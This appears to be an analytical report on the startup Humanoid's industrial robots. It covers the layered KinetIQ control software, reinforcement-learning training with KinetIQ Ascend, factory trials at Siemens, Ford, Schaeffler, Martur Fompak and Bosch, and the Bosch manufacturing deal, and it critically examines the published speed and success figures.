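Much of the speed came from simulation. Engineers normally build a part, test it and order another if it is too weak. Humanoid did more of this testing on a computer, using Nvidia's Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab. For the two-legged robot, it compared six leg designs, calculating joint loads and weight distribution, and chose the actuators before making any parts. It also used simulated camera images to find blind spots, Oitzman reports. Virtual copies of the robots used the same software interfaces as the real ones,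 so programmers could test their code without waiting for the hardware.

The two-legged robot also learned to walk in simulation, through reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Humanoid ran 52.5 million seconds of practice in two days. That is about 20 months of practice, though the company says nearly 19. The practice could run about 300 times faster than real time because a computer can simulate many robots at once. The real robot took its first steps after training equivalent to 3.2 million seconds, or 37 days, and walked stably within 48 hours of final assembly.

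These development times are impressive for prototypes. The second was probably quicker partly because Humanoid could reuse work from the first, including the hands. But simulation is much less useful for predicting whether a gearbox will survive years of 20-hour days, and the short development time is no evidence that it will.

### What is known about Beta

When Humanoid introduced the wheeled Alpha in September 2025, it said factory tests would help shape Beta, due in the third quarter of 2026, Reuters reported. Beta has since been delayed to the fourth quarter.

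The only design change Humanoid has specified is a higher payload. Stasinopoulos told Forbes that the next version should lift 20 kg, up from 15. Humanoid.guide's September summary says that Beta will double Alpha's capacity of 10 kg, also to 20 kg. The improvement is therefore either a third or 100%, depending on what Alpha can carry. Humanoid has not said whether Beta will be lighter or run longer on a charge, though either would matter just as much to a factory that wants 20 hours of work a day. Even 20 kg would not match Agility's two-legged Digit, which Kelly saw lifting 50-pound (23 kg) containers onto a conveyor belt.

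## How the KinetIQ software runs the robots

All of Humanoid's robots run on KinetIQ, which has four layers. The top layer assigns jobs to a fleet of robots, and the bottom one controls the joints of a single robot. Each layer sets goals for the one below it. Humanoid described the design on 5 February 2026 in two articles on its website, *Introducing KinetIQ* and the more technical *KinetIQ*.

The company numbers the layers from System 3 at the top to System 0 at the bottom. The numbers extend a convention from psychology, in which System 1 is quick, intuitive thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking.

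| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | How often it runs | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 3: fleet | Jobs and priorities from the customer's software, reports from robots | Tasks for each robot | Every few seconds or minutes | Wrong or late information about stock and robots |
| System 2: planning | A task, camera images, progress reports | Short instructions such as "lift the tote" | Every second to every minute or so | A bad plan, or a failure that goes unnoticed |
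| System 1: movement | An instruction, camera images, the robot's posture | Target positions for hands and torso | 5 to 10 times a second | Objects and situations unlike those in training |
| System 0: joint control | Target positions | Commands to the joints | 50 times a second | Targets out of reach, heavy knocks, broken parts |

### What each layer does

The fleet layer exchanges data with the software that a customer already uses to manage orders and stock, so an error in the stock records can send a robot to fetch a tote that isn't there. It keeps reassigning work as robots finish, break down or get new orders, rather than following one plan for the whole day. Humanoid compares its method to a Petri net, a diagram of processes that run at the same time. Tokens stand for robots, jobs or objects, and a token can move only when certain conditions hold. For example, a tote's token might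 move from "on the rack" to "in transit" only if a robot is free and the conveyor has room.

The planning layer runs a language model that can also process images. It treats everything the robot can do as a tool, from driving and gripping to resetting its own hardware. Each tool has conditions for its use and a set of possible outcomes. The planner works with simple facts, such as whether the robot is holding a tote, and leaves exact positions to the layers below. This lets it tolerate network delays and use large models that would be too slow to steer an arm. But language models make mistakes, and a wrong step in the plan can waste a trip across the warehouse.

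System 1 is a **vision-language-action model** (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a plain-language instruction into movements. Humanoid starts with a vision-language model, which has learned from internet pictures and text to recognise objects and connect them with words. Engineers then add a part that produces movements and train the model on recordings of robots that people steer by remote control. The model learns to copy what the operator did in a similar situation, which is called imitation learning. The VLA replaces separate programs for recognising objects, making decisions and planning movements, which used to break easily.

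The model predicts movements in chunks. A chunk normally covers two seconds at 30 positions a second, or 60 positions, according to Humanoid's article *KinetIQ Ascend* (25 June 2026). The robot carries out only the first 200 milliseconds, about six positions, before switching to a new chunk. The rest is a reserve in case the next calculation is late. To avoid a jerk at each switch, Humanoid gives the model the movements the robot will make while the model calculates the next chunk.

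Humanoid concedes that vision-language-action models (VLAs) can't yet perform arbitrary new tasks without training. They also model physics poorly, because they learned mostly from static material. The company therefore has to teach its robots each skill. It wants trainers without an engineering degree to be able to teach a skill in hours, from a few demonstrations.

System 0 works out how to bend the joints so that the hands reach their targets. For the arms it uses inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint angles needed to put a hand in a given position. Beneath it, a simpler control loop runs 1,000 times a second and lets the joints give way on impact. System 0 can also enforce strict rules, such as fixing the hands' positions relative to each other when both hold a tote, so that the arms don't crush or twist the box.

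Humanoid's two February articles differ on how the robots' joints are controlled. *Introducing KinetIQ* says both robots use whole-body control trained by trial and error, while the technical article says only the two-legged robot's legs are controlled this way. The technical article is probably right, since it explains the choice in detail. If so, the wheeled robot's joint control is mostly conventional engineering, which makes it easier to predict.

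### Moving totes from the rack to the conveyor

Suppose a supervisor gives the instruction "move these totes from the rack to the conveyor". Going by Humanoid's descriptions, the software would handle it roughly like this:

1. The fleet layer creates a job for each tote, looks for free robots and gives the first job to one of them.
2. That robot's planner splits the job into steps: drive to the rack, find the tote, lift it, drive to the conveyor, put it down and check that it is there.
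3. For the lift, the planner sends "lift the tote" to the VLA. The VLA uses the camera images to calculate where the hands should go, and updates the targets several times a second.
4. System 0 moves the arms to those targets and keeps the hands the right distance apart once they hold the tote.
5. The planner confirms the lift and starts the next step. When the tote is on the conveyor, the fleet layer reports this to the warehouse software and assigns the next job.

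The VLA predicts both movements and how many steps remain until the task is complete. During a good lift, the number of remaining steps falls towards zero. If it stops falling, for example because one hand slips, the planner can order another attempt or try a different approach. If that fails too, the planner reports the problem to the fleet layer, which requests help from a person. The person can type a hint or take over the arms by remote control. Meanwhile, the fleet layer can give the other totes to another robot. Humanoid records these interventions and uses them for training.

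This works only if the software detects the slip. In one of Humanoid's own tests, some failures were false positives, in which the robot reported a successful grip but had picked nothing up. In the tote example, it might then drive to the conveyor empty-handed unless the planner's camera check caught the mistake. Humanoid hasn't published how often the false positives occurred.

### How KinetIQ Ascend trains the robots

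**Reinforcement learning**, the trial-and-error method that taught the two-legged robot to walk, gives actions a numerical reward and adjusts the software so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. KinetIQ Ascend applies this method to the VLA. Humanoid adopted it because a robot that copies an operator can't become much faster or better than the operator, and it learns little about which mistakes to avoid.

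Ascend starts with a vision-language-action (VLA) model that has already learned a task by imitation. A real Alpha robot then practises the task around the clock for several days. Its on-board computer runs the model and sends a record of each attempt to a server, which uses the records to improve the model and sends the new version back. The improved model therefore runs from the start on the type of machine that will do the job.

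The reward is simple:

reward = task success + α × recoverable error.

The second term is a penalty for mistakes such as a failed grip, and α sets its weight. Humanoid rewards speed by discounting later rewards, so speed has no term of its own. A success after *t* steps counts as γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ were 0.99, a success after 50 steps would be worth 0.61 and one after 100 steps 0.37. Humanoid hasn't published its γ. The company avoids more elaborate rewards because the software often learns to collect them without doing the job properly.

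To update the model, Humanoid uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that keeps each change small. It compares how likely the model was to choose an action before and after an update:

ratio = new probability / old probability.

Once this ratio moves too far from 1, the method gives no credit for pushing it further away. These probabilities are hard to calculate because Humanoid's model uses flow matching, which produces a movement by refining random numbers in several steps. The company adds extra randomness to one of the steps, which makes the probabilities easy to calculate and also makes the robot try slightly different movements.

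Some of those movements could damage the robot. If the force at the wrist gets too high, the software stops the robot and reverses its last movements to pull the arm away. The attempt then ends without a reward for success. In Humanoid's tests, these stops became rarer as training went on.

Humanoid also makes the robot faster during training by playing back its movements at a higher rate. In one run, the rate rose from 60 positions a second to 75 and then 90. At 75, the average reward fell from about 0.8 to 0.4 before practice restored it, mainly because the gripper couldn't close any faster and the arm pulled away too early. The robot could not have recovered from a jump straight to 90.

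Results on real hardware can improve for reasons unrelated to training. In one run the reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the original model improved just as much over the same period. Humanoid now uses the original model for about a tenth of all attempts and measures progress against it. This makes the improvements more believable than a before-and-after comparison would.

### "1.5 times human speed" and "99% success"

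Humanoid published results for three tasks:

| Task | Practice time | Success | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving steel bearing rings from a bin to a conveyor | About 5 days | 60% → 67% of grip attempts | 291 → 412 rings an hour |
| Handing a bottle to a person | About 3 days | 80% → 98% | Up 85% |
| Lifting a tote from a table | About 4 days | 77.6% → 98.9% | 122 → 279 totes an hour |

Koetsier combines two figures for Ascend, 1.5 times human speed and a 99% success rate, that come from different tasks. The success rate is for lifting totes. The speed is for handling bearing rings, where a third of the grip attempts still failed. The robot recovered from these failures without help, so they slowed the work but didn't stop it.

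"Human speed" is also misleading. The 1.5 is the ratio of the playback rates, 90 to 60, and is relative to the demonstrations the robot learned from. In those, a person steered the robot by remote control, which is usually much slower than working by hand. The average cycle, from picking up the rings to returning for more, fell from 27.2 to 19.5 seconds, so the robot actually became about 1.4 times as fast. At 412 rings an hour, it moves one every 8.7 seconds. A worker could probably work faster, but Humanoid hasn't published a comparison.

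The tote result covers only the lift from the table to chest height. The robot didn't carry the tote anywhere or put it down at a destination. An average attempt took 12.8 seconds, which gives

3,600 / 12.8 × 0.989 = 278 successful lifts an hour.

That is almost exactly the published 279, so Humanoid seems to have left out the time to set up the next tote. In a factory trial at Siemens, the robot managed 60 complete tote moves an hour, according to ChemXplore's *Siemens tests Humanoid HMND 01 powered by NVIDIA physical AI*.

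Humanoid has not published the number of test attempts behind any of these results, and Humanoid.guide notes that there is no independent benchmark. The number of attempts matters because the company's target is a 99.9% success rate. At that rate, a robot lifting totes non-stop would fail about once every three and a half hours, compared with about three times an hour at 98.9%. By a common statistical rule, showing with 95% confidence that the robot meets the target would take about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At 279 lifts an hour, that is about 11 hours of lifting, so Humanoid could run the test within a few days, even with pauses to reset the table.

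The most useful result may be that the training carried over to other objects. In the handover task, the robot practised only with water bottles, but its output also rose by 40% with snack cans and 13% with soft bags. With the rings, it practised only picking, and it could still place them on the conveyor afterwards. If this holds for other tasks, Humanoid won't need days of practice for every object a customer handles.

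### Why simulated skills can fail on real objects

Practice in simulation is much cheaper than practice on real robots, but a simulator only approximates the real world. Real totes bend, metal parts can be oily, glare affects cameras and motors respond with a slight delay. Gripping is especially sensitive to these differences because a small error in friction or position can determine whether an object slips. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse by rewarding tricks that work only in the simulator.

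Engineers commonly deal with differences between the simulator and the real robot in two ways. They can randomly vary friction, weight and other conditions during training so that the robot learns to cope with a wide range, or they can measure the real robot carefully and adjust the simulator to match. For the legs of its two-legged robot, Humanoid relies mainly on measurement and uses only a little random variation, because too much makes the robot overcautious.

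Humanoid avoids the problem for gripping by training on real robots. It uses simulation to develop its methods and test them on virtual copies of its workstations. In an announcement that evidently dates from January 2026, Humanoid (2025) claimed that it could train a skill from scratch and have it running on a real robot within 24 hours. That is probably the time to a first working version, since Ascend needs several more days.

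Other researchers' results support this caution. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) matched a real camera and arm to simulated ones, then tested a model that had practised closing a drawer in simulation. The model succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, the same as without the practice, though its movements were more direct. Ten attempts are too few to rule out a modest difference. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hochedel and Lalonde, 2026) found that models with promising results on recorded data became unstable when they controlled a real industrial arm.

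Humanoid nevertheless uses simulation to argue that more practice will be enough to reach its reliability target. Its simulated robots now routinely achieve 100% success, and the real robot's progress has followed the same curve. But the real robot has covered only part of that curve, and the last few failures it must eliminate may well have causes that the simulator leaves out, such as a worn gripper or a damaged tote.

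### How KinetIQ compares with other robot software

Much of KinetIQ's design is common practice. *Part III* of an online survey of humanoid robots finds versions of a three-layer design in the software of Figure, AgiBot, Nvidia and Boston Dynamics. Nvidia's GR00T N1 also uses flow matching, as does π0.5, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence.

Other models can also predict their own progress. *LM-X* (2026) describes one that succeeded in 73.5% of attempts across seven real-world tasks, with 20 attempts per task. The rate was 50.7% for a newer version of GR00T and 36.4% for π0.5. Humanoid's 98.9% is far higher, but the tasks were different and its robot had four days to practise a single task.

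The fleet layer is more distinctive. RoboHorizon's *The Dueling Architectures* (2026) contrasts it with Figure's Helix 02, which concentrates on a single neural network for long household tasks. A factory with a hundred robots needs software to coordinate them, but it is unclear how well the fleet layer works at that scale, because the test results in Humanoid's technical articles are almost all about movement.

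Humanoid believes that Ascend is the first published demonstration of reinforcement learning on "production VLAs" with a real two-armed humanoid robot. The claim depends on those qualifiers, because earlier projects had used reinforcement learning on real robots and on a VLA. Google's QT-Opt learned to grip from more than 580,000 real attempts years earlier, as *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) recounts. *π*0.6* (2025) reported reinforcement learning on a VLA seven months before Humanoid did. The robots in that paper made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes. Training roughly halved their failures and more than doubled their output on some of the harder tasks.

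Humanoid acknowledges that its training method closely resembles a published one. Its own contributions seem mostly practical. For example, it found that an idle arm slowly drifted out of position during long training runs. The reward covered only the movements the robot carried out, so the model gradually stopped producing chunks of movements that followed smoothly from one another. Humanoid fixed this by penalizing chunks that don't begin where the previous one left off.

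Other methods also compete with practice on real robots. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) used feedback from a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. The feedback raised average success on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. If such methods become reliable enough, days of practice on expensive hardware will be less of an advantage.

Humanoid's longer-term plan is for robots to keep learning at customers' sites. The software would count each rescue by a supervisor as a failure to avoid. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) showed that a fleet can improve from its own work, though with a different method. It pooled the experience of up to 96 robots and trained a shared model to copy their successful attempts, especially the parts that resembled the moments before a failure. The success rate for packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, and rates across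 five tasks reached between 93.3% and 99.2%. Each task was tested in 120 trials on two robots that had not collected any of the training data.

In the 96-robot experiment, people had to judge every attempt and reset the workstations, which a busy factory may not want its staff to do. Humanoid's plan would save some of that work, but its robots couldn't learn from failures that supervisors miss.

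## What the factory trials measured

Humanoid has tested its robots at Siemens, Ford, Schaeffler, Bosch and the car-parts supplier Martur Fompak, but it published speeds and success rates only for Siemens and Ford. The best-known result comes from Siemens' electronics factory in Erlangen, where the wheeled robot moved 60 totes an hour with a success rate above 90%. Siemens has confirmed both figures. Press reports also say the robot worked an eight-hour shift, but this is probably a misreading.

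### The eight hours at Siemens

The robot took totes from a stack, carried them to a conveyor and put them down where workers could collect them, until the stack was gone. Humanoid first rehearsed the job at a replica of the workstation in its lab, then spent two weeks at the factory. Humanoid (2026) announced the results on 15 January, three months before Siemens did. By Humanoid's account, the robot met every target: 60 totes moved an hour, two sizes of tote, more than 30 minutes of continuous work without help, and more than eight hours of "uptime".

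The longest unbroken run that Humanoid claims is "more than 30 minutes". Humanoid hasn't defined uptime here, but the term normally means the time a machine is switched on and able to work, which can include waiting and can be the sum of several sessions. A robot that runs for about four hours on a charge would have had to recharge or change batteries to work for eight, and neither company has said how it did this.

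The 30-minute figure got lost as the story spread. Siemens' April press release left it out and kept the eight hours of uptime, although a newsletter on the company's community site, Siemens' *Industry Signals* (2026), gives both. Four days after the press release, The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens' Erlangen plant* (2026) reported the uptime as eight hours of autonomous tote-handling, and the outlet's July report on the funding round repeated the claim. All About Industries' *Humanoid robots why the industry needs wheels instead of legs* dates the test to spring 2026, but that probably reflects Siemens' announcement rather than a second, longer trial.

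People probably helped the robot at times. Humanoid reports an "overall" success rate and an "autonomous" one, both above 90%, and it would have little reason to separate them if the robot had moved every tote by itself. Neither company has said how often people helped, or whether they did so by hand or by remote control.

### What 90% means over a shift

Suppose the robot did keep up its pace for a full eight-hour shift. It would complete 60 × 8 = 480 moves. If nine attempts in ten succeed, that takes

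480 / 0.90 = 533 attempts,

so about 53 fail, or one every nine minutes. At a 99% success rate it takes 485 attempts and about five fail, roughly one every hour and a half. Siemens and Humanoid give the rate only as "above 90%", so 53 is an upper limit, and the real number may have been much lower. Humanoid has since reached 98.9% in its own tests of KinetIQ Ascend, but only for lifting a tote off a table.

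The time lost to those failures depends mostly on who fixes them. If a grip slips and the robot tries again, the factory loses a few seconds, and a measured rate of 60 completed moves an hour already includes the delay. If a worker has to walk over, the failure also takes up that person's time. If each rescue takes three minutes, a robot with a 90% success rate would need 160 minutes of attention per shift, and one attendant could look after three robots at most. At 99%, each robot would need about 15 minutes, and one attendant could manage around 30 robots. The three minutes is a guess, but whatever the true figure is, an attendant can cover about eleven times as many robots at 99% as at 90%.

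All failures also count equally in the success rate, even though a tote that falls in front of the conveyor can stop everyone's work and one that stays on the stack is only a nuisance.

The half-hour run is mildly encouraging. At 60 moves an hour, it included at least 30 moves. If each attempt had a 90% chance of success, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. So unless Humanoid picked the best of many runs, the robot either recovered from some failures without help or succeeded well over 90% of the time.

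### One hour at Ford

The results from Ford's Innovation Centre in Cologne were better. Humanoid (2026) reported on 20 January that the robot carried totes with 8 kg loads between workstations for an hour without interruption, twice the target time. It made 83 picks an hour, against an expected 50, and succeeded in 97% of its autonomous attempts. The software needed only one hour of data collection on the robot, because Humanoid had already trained it on recordings from elsewhere.

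In a second task, the robot used both arms to take a thin sheet-metal body part from a shelf and lay it on a table. Handling such flexible parts is hard to automate, so this may be the more interesting of the two results, but Humanoid gave no success rate for it.

Ford's test area was easier than a working production line. Automation News' *Robots on the line* describes safety barriers around the robot, which carried its loads a few feet from one bench to another. Sokolov told the magazine that the company had tuned the navigation to that spot and that a whole plant would need much better mapping and more safety checks. He also conceded that real industrial use requires longer running times than the roughly 60 minutes demonstrated.

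An hour is also too short to measure reliability well. If the 97% comes from that single run, it is based on about 86 attempts with three failures, and the long-run success rate could plausibly be from 90% to 99%.

The trial at Ford's Cologne centre was shorter than the six weeks given in some reports, such as Euronews (2026). Humanoid wrote in its original press release that its team had worked on the two tasks "over six weeks", but those six weeks included preparation in its lab (Automation News). The company hasn't said how many days the robot spent in Cologne.

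### Schaeffler, Martur Fompak and Bosch

The Schaeffler trial came first and led to the most business. In October 2025, a pre-Alpha robot picked loose metal bearing rings out of bins at Schaeffler's Erlangen site and put them on a table for further processing. Humanoid described the setting as "near-production" and said the trial fully met expectations, but gave no results.

The companies said they chose this job because a conventional robot arm would stand idle too much of the time to earn back its cost, whereas a mobile robot can serve several machines and handle many types of ring. They planned a second phase with the Alpha robot in a real production environment, with its noise and dust. eWeek's *This Industrial Humanoid Robot Just Hit a Major Milestone This Month* reports that the Alpha did the same task on Schaeffler's stand at the CES technology fair in January 2026. Neither company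 seems to have published results from the second phase.

In Humanoid's own Ascend test with bearing rings, the closest thing to a public measurement, a third of the grip attempts still failed. Schaeffler signed a binding contract in May anyway, presumably because it had seen more data than the public or expects the robots to improve before most of them arrive.

At Martur Fompak, the robot carried boxes from a pallet to a trolley in January and February 2026. The third partner was the German software company SAP, whose warehouse software sent the robot its tasks over the internet. Humanoid's *HMND 01 Alpha goes to work* (2026) calls this the first time a customer's business software had controlled the robot in live production. This is useful because a factory won't want a separate control system for every machine. The robot handled three types of box weighing up to 8 kg. The load at Ford was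 also 8 kg, the heaviest Humanoid has reported from the trials and about half the robot's specified payload.

SAP's *Martur Fompak International*, a customer story on the software company's website, advertises "5x greater future state work efficiency". "Future state" means the figure is a projection for mass production, not a measurement of what the robot did in the trial. SAP also claims early gains in throughput and accuracy but gives no numbers for them.

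In Bosch's trial at Bühl in March 2026, the robots moved boxes of five sizes and different weights from a conveyor to a trolley. They also had to handle boxes arriving on several conveyors, which is harder than emptying one stack. Humanoid (2026) said the trial "achieved its objectives" and that it confirmed the approach was technically ready and could be scaled up. The company published no speed, success rate or running time, so outsiders can't check either conclusion.

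| Trial | Task | Longest reported run | Speed and success | What the customer has confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffler, Erlangen | Bearing rings from bins to a table | – | – | An executive called it successful |
| Siemens, Erlangen | Totes from a stack to a conveyor | More than 30 minutes | 60 an hour, above 90% | Speed, success rate and uptime |
| Ford, Cologne | Totes between workstations; a sheet-metal part | 1 hour | 83 an hour, 97% (totes only) | No statement in the announcement |
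| Martur Fompak | Boxes from a pallet to a trolley | – | – | Staff praised it, without measurements |
| Bosch, Bühl | Boxes from a conveyor to a trolley | – | – | Bosch called it successful |

Siemens is the only customer to have publicly endorsed any figures, but it has its own interest in the trial because it used the same press release to promote its factory software. Bosch's assessment comes from a report in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, which *Bosch начнет серийное производство гуманоидных роботов* (Belkin, 2026) relayed. By then Bosch was already Humanoid's manufacturer and one of its shareholders. Schaeffler's assessment is worth a little more because Schaeffler gave it before investing in Humanoid.

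Humanoid may also have run less successful trials that nobody has publicised. Sokolov told Automation News that the company had completed seven proofs of concept in less than two years, and these five customers account for at most five of them.

The trials still seem to have been more than staged demonstrations. The robot did a recognisable factory job on the premises of five industrial companies. Two of them, Schaeffler and Bosch, have since invested in Humanoid. Schaeffler also ordered robots, and Bosch agreed to build them.

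### How the robot compares with a worker

None of the five customers has published how fast its own staff do the same job. The nearest comparison comes from UBTech, a Chinese robot maker. Its chief brand officer said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 robots were 30% to 50% as productive as people, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). The figure is unusually credible for a company statement because UBTech had an incentive to give a higher one.

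If the same ratio held for Humanoid's robot at Siemens, a worker would move 120 to 200 totes an hour, or one every 18 to 30 seconds. That sounds about right for carrying a box from a stack to a nearby conveyor, though few people would keep up that pace all day. The Figure robots at BMW's South Carolina plant were also "still slower than humans", the company's logistics chief said in August, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026), which cited The New York Times.

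A slower robot can still be worth having if it works longer. A robot that moves 60 totes an hour would move 1,200 in 20 hours, while a worker who moves 120 an hour would move 960 in eight. But Humanoid has published no trial in which the robot worked close to 20 hours a day.

Schaeffler already uses a robot for similar work. At its plant in South Carolina, Agility's Digit takes about a minute to carry a 25-pound (11 kg) basket from a press to a conveyor, according to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*. It works behind a plexiglass barrier for two four-hour shifts, with a break to recharge, and replaced a worker who became a supervisor. Agility says Digit costs $10 to $25 an hour, while an entry-level job at the plant pays $20. If Digit is also half as fast as a person, it saves nothing on wages even at $10 an hour, because it takes two hours to do one hour of a person's work.

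Humanoid robots compete with simpler machines as well as with people. Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told The New York Times that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs more cheaply. Schaeffler's reasoning about idle robot arms is a good answer for bearing rings, but Armstrong may well be right about moving totes from one fixed place to another all day.

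### What a longer deployment looks like

Figure's robots spent 11 months at BMW in South Carolina, loading sheet-metal parts into a welding machine. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, Figure's own account, reports that they ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Siemens had Humanoid's robot for two weeks. Even if it had worked eight hours on each of ten working days, which Humanoid doesn't claim, it would have run for 80 hours, about a sixteenth of the total for Figure's robots.

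BMW's job was also more demanding. The robot had to place three parts to within 5 mm and complete each cycle in 84 seconds. Figure aimed to load all three correctly in more than 99% of cycles, with no human intervention during a shift. It published these targets without saying how often the robots met them, so its record is less informative than the totals suggest. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts are 30,000 cycles, and

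1,250 hours / 30,000 = 150 seconds per cycle.

That is well above 84 seconds, although the robots probably spent part of the time waiting for the production line.

Agility has a longer record of moving totes. Its robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 of them at a warehouse of the logistics company GXO by November 2025, according to Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025). At the speed measured at Siemens, one of Humanoid's robots would need 208 eight-hour shifts to move 100,000 totes. Agility published no failure rate either.

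Chinese companies have also moved on to longer tests. Eight AgiBot robots worked around the clock on a tablet production line from 23 to 28 June 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). In November Xiaomi announced that its robots had completed an eight-hour shift at its car factory. They reportedly recharged twice, but Xiaomi didn't publish how many parts they sorted (Maxam, *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*, 2026). TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reported that Xiaomi's success rate had risen from 90.2% in March to 98% in some tasks by July. Humanoid may therefore be able to improve on its 90% fairly quickly too.

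In Humanoid's short trials, its robot did one kind of job at a time. The company hasn't reported a shift in which the robot switched between jobs or worked with no engineers at hand. A few hours of work also couldn't reveal much about wear. At BMW, the forearm failed more often than any other part of Figure's robot. Motors, wiring and electronics share a tight space there that gets hot. After six months of daily use, Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model.

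## How Bosch is to build the robots

Humanoid and Bosch announced their manufacturing agreement on 21 May 2026, two months after the trial at Bühl. It covers robots for the European market. Bosch will build the HMND 01 and advise Humanoid on hardware design, production, the supply chain and costs. Robert Bosch Robotics, which Bosch set up to develop and sell robot technology, will do the work.

Humanoid keeps the rest of the work. Its engineers will continue developing the robot in London, according to Stuttgarter Nachrichten, and the company sells directly to customers. Under its contract with Schaeffler, Humanoid also handles maintenance, software updates and round-the-clock technical support. These service arrangements may change as the fleet grows, because the companies had not disclosed a long-term service model, according to Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid HMND 01 secures Bosch manufacturing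 deal for Europe*.

### What the companies have not disclosed

Neither company has disclosed the price Humanoid pays per robot, the minimum number it must order or whether the deal is exclusive. It is also unclear who pays for tooling, meaning the moulds, fixtures and test equipment made for one product.

Tooling adds a lot to the cost of each robot when volumes are low. If the tooling costs $10 million, which is only a guess, it adds $20,000 per robot over 500 robots and $1,000 over 10,000. If Humanoid pays for it, the money probably comes out of its Series A. If Bosch pays, it will want a guaranteed minimum order, and Humanoid could end up paying for robots it can't sell.

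The deal can't be fully exclusive on either side, because Humanoid plans to use several manufacturers by 2030 and Bosch works with other robot startups. Bosch may still have the sole right to build Humanoid's robots for Europe.

Some competitors do far more of this work themselves. Humanoid.guide, citing a Forbes article, reports that 1X makes its own motors, batteries and even copper coils, and that Figure is also trying to make more of its own parts. Humanoid has far less money than Figure, so it could hardly have afforded to do the same. But relying on Bosch gives it less control over schedules and priorities. If a carmaker's urgent order conflicted with an order for a few hundred robots, Bosch would probably put the carmaker first, although its stake in Humanoid gives it some reason to care about the robots.

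### From prototype to series product

A company documentary describes the Alpha machines as research prototypes, not optimised for mass manufacture or long-term reliability, according to LA Weekly's *Artem Sokolov Humanoid*. The article is otherwise close to advertising, which makes this admission more believable.

An engineer who builds a prototype by hand can file down a part that doesn't fit or reroute a cable that gets in the way. On a production line, people who didn't design the robot have to build every unit the same way, from parts that fit the first time.

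Bosch's method is called Design for Excellence, or DfX, where the X stands for whichever quality the engineers are working on. Humanoid lists manufacturability, reliability, serviceability and cost. It has not published the resulting changes to the robot, so the examples below only illustrate the method.

Manufacturability mostly means fewer parts and easier assembly. A bracket made of five machined pieces and a dozen screws might become a single casting. The mould is expensive, but each bracket is then cheap to make and quick to fit. Engineers can also shape parts so they fit only one way round, and use the same actuator in several joints so the factory stocks fewer types.

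**Reliability** work involves looking for the parts that will fail first, such as the forearms of Figure's robots at BMW. Finding them on a test bench is much cheaper than finding them in hundreds of robots at customers' sites.

**Serviceability** means that a technician can replace an actuator, or a whole arm, without taking the torso apart. Humanoid has a strong incentive to make its robots easy to repair because its Robot-as-a-Service contracts include maintenance, so it pays for every hour of repair work.

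Cost depends partly on having a second supplier for important parts. A sole supplier can raise its price, and a problem at its factory can halt production. Humanoid wants to build in Europe for European customers and follow a "China plus one" approach to its supply chain, Humanoid.guide reports. This normally means buying from China while keeping another source elsewhere. A second supplier can't make a part without exact drawings and tolerances, which a hand-built prototype may lack.

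A production line also needs test stations, because small defect rates add up in a machine with so many joints. Suppose the robot has 29 actuators, one for each degree of freedom in its body, and 99% of them are good. The chance that a robot has no bad actuator is

0.99²⁹ = 0.75.

A quarter of the robots would then have at least one faulty joint. Factories therefore test actuators before installing them and arms before attaching them to the torso. Knutsson reports in *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China* that a new Chinese factory has 24 assembly stages and 77 inspection checks, and can finish a robot every 30 minutes, or up to 10,000 a year.

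The parts for a humanoid robot typically cost between $30,000 and $150,000, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. For 500 robots, that is $15 million to $75 million before assembly. McKinsey says suppliers won't invest in dedicated production lines while volumes are low, and customers won't buy in volume while the robots are expensive. Bosch may be able to lower the cost of parts that resemble the ones it uses in cars, because it already buys and makes motors and sensors in very large numbers.

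### Bühl from August 2027

Bosch has manufactured at Bühl since 1965, and the plant leads the international production network of its electrical drives division, according to Bosch. Heise online's *Bühl als Pioniermodell* (2026) reported that the robots will arrive there after years of job cuts. They may not bring many jobs back at first, because Bosch is starting with small numbers.

A Humanoid spokesperson said series production will start in August 2027, and the company expects Bosch to build several hundred robots in Bühl that year, according to Belkin, citing the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung. Bosch has confirmed that it will build the robots but won't discuss quantities or staffing, according to All About Industries' *Bosch Plans to Build Humanoid Robots Starting Next Year*.

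That article gives only the year, as does Loupia, whose headline has production planned "dès 2027" (from 2027). Readers could easily take this to mean early 2027, but it doesn't contradict the August date, which is more specific and comes from the company. All About Industries also describes the robots as having legs, which is probably a mistake, since Humanoid plans to mass-produce only the wheeled version.

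An August start leaves five months of production in 2027, or about 105 working days. If "several hundred" means 500, Bosch will finish about five robots a day. The Chinese factory can build five in two and a half hours. Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Bosch startet 2027 Produktion von Robotern im Schwarzwald* (2026) describes the plan as series production in small numbers.

*Humanoid partners with Bosch, Schaeffler to scale robot production* (Demaitre, 2026) gives Sokolov's timetable: Beta in late 2026, a further generation called Gamma in 2027 and the mass-production version from 2028. Belkin reports that Bühl will start with Gamma, so the robots built in 2027 won't be the final design. It would make sense for the companies to hold off on expensive moulds until the 2028 design is ready, and a few hundred Gamma robots would let Bosch practise on a product that is still changing.

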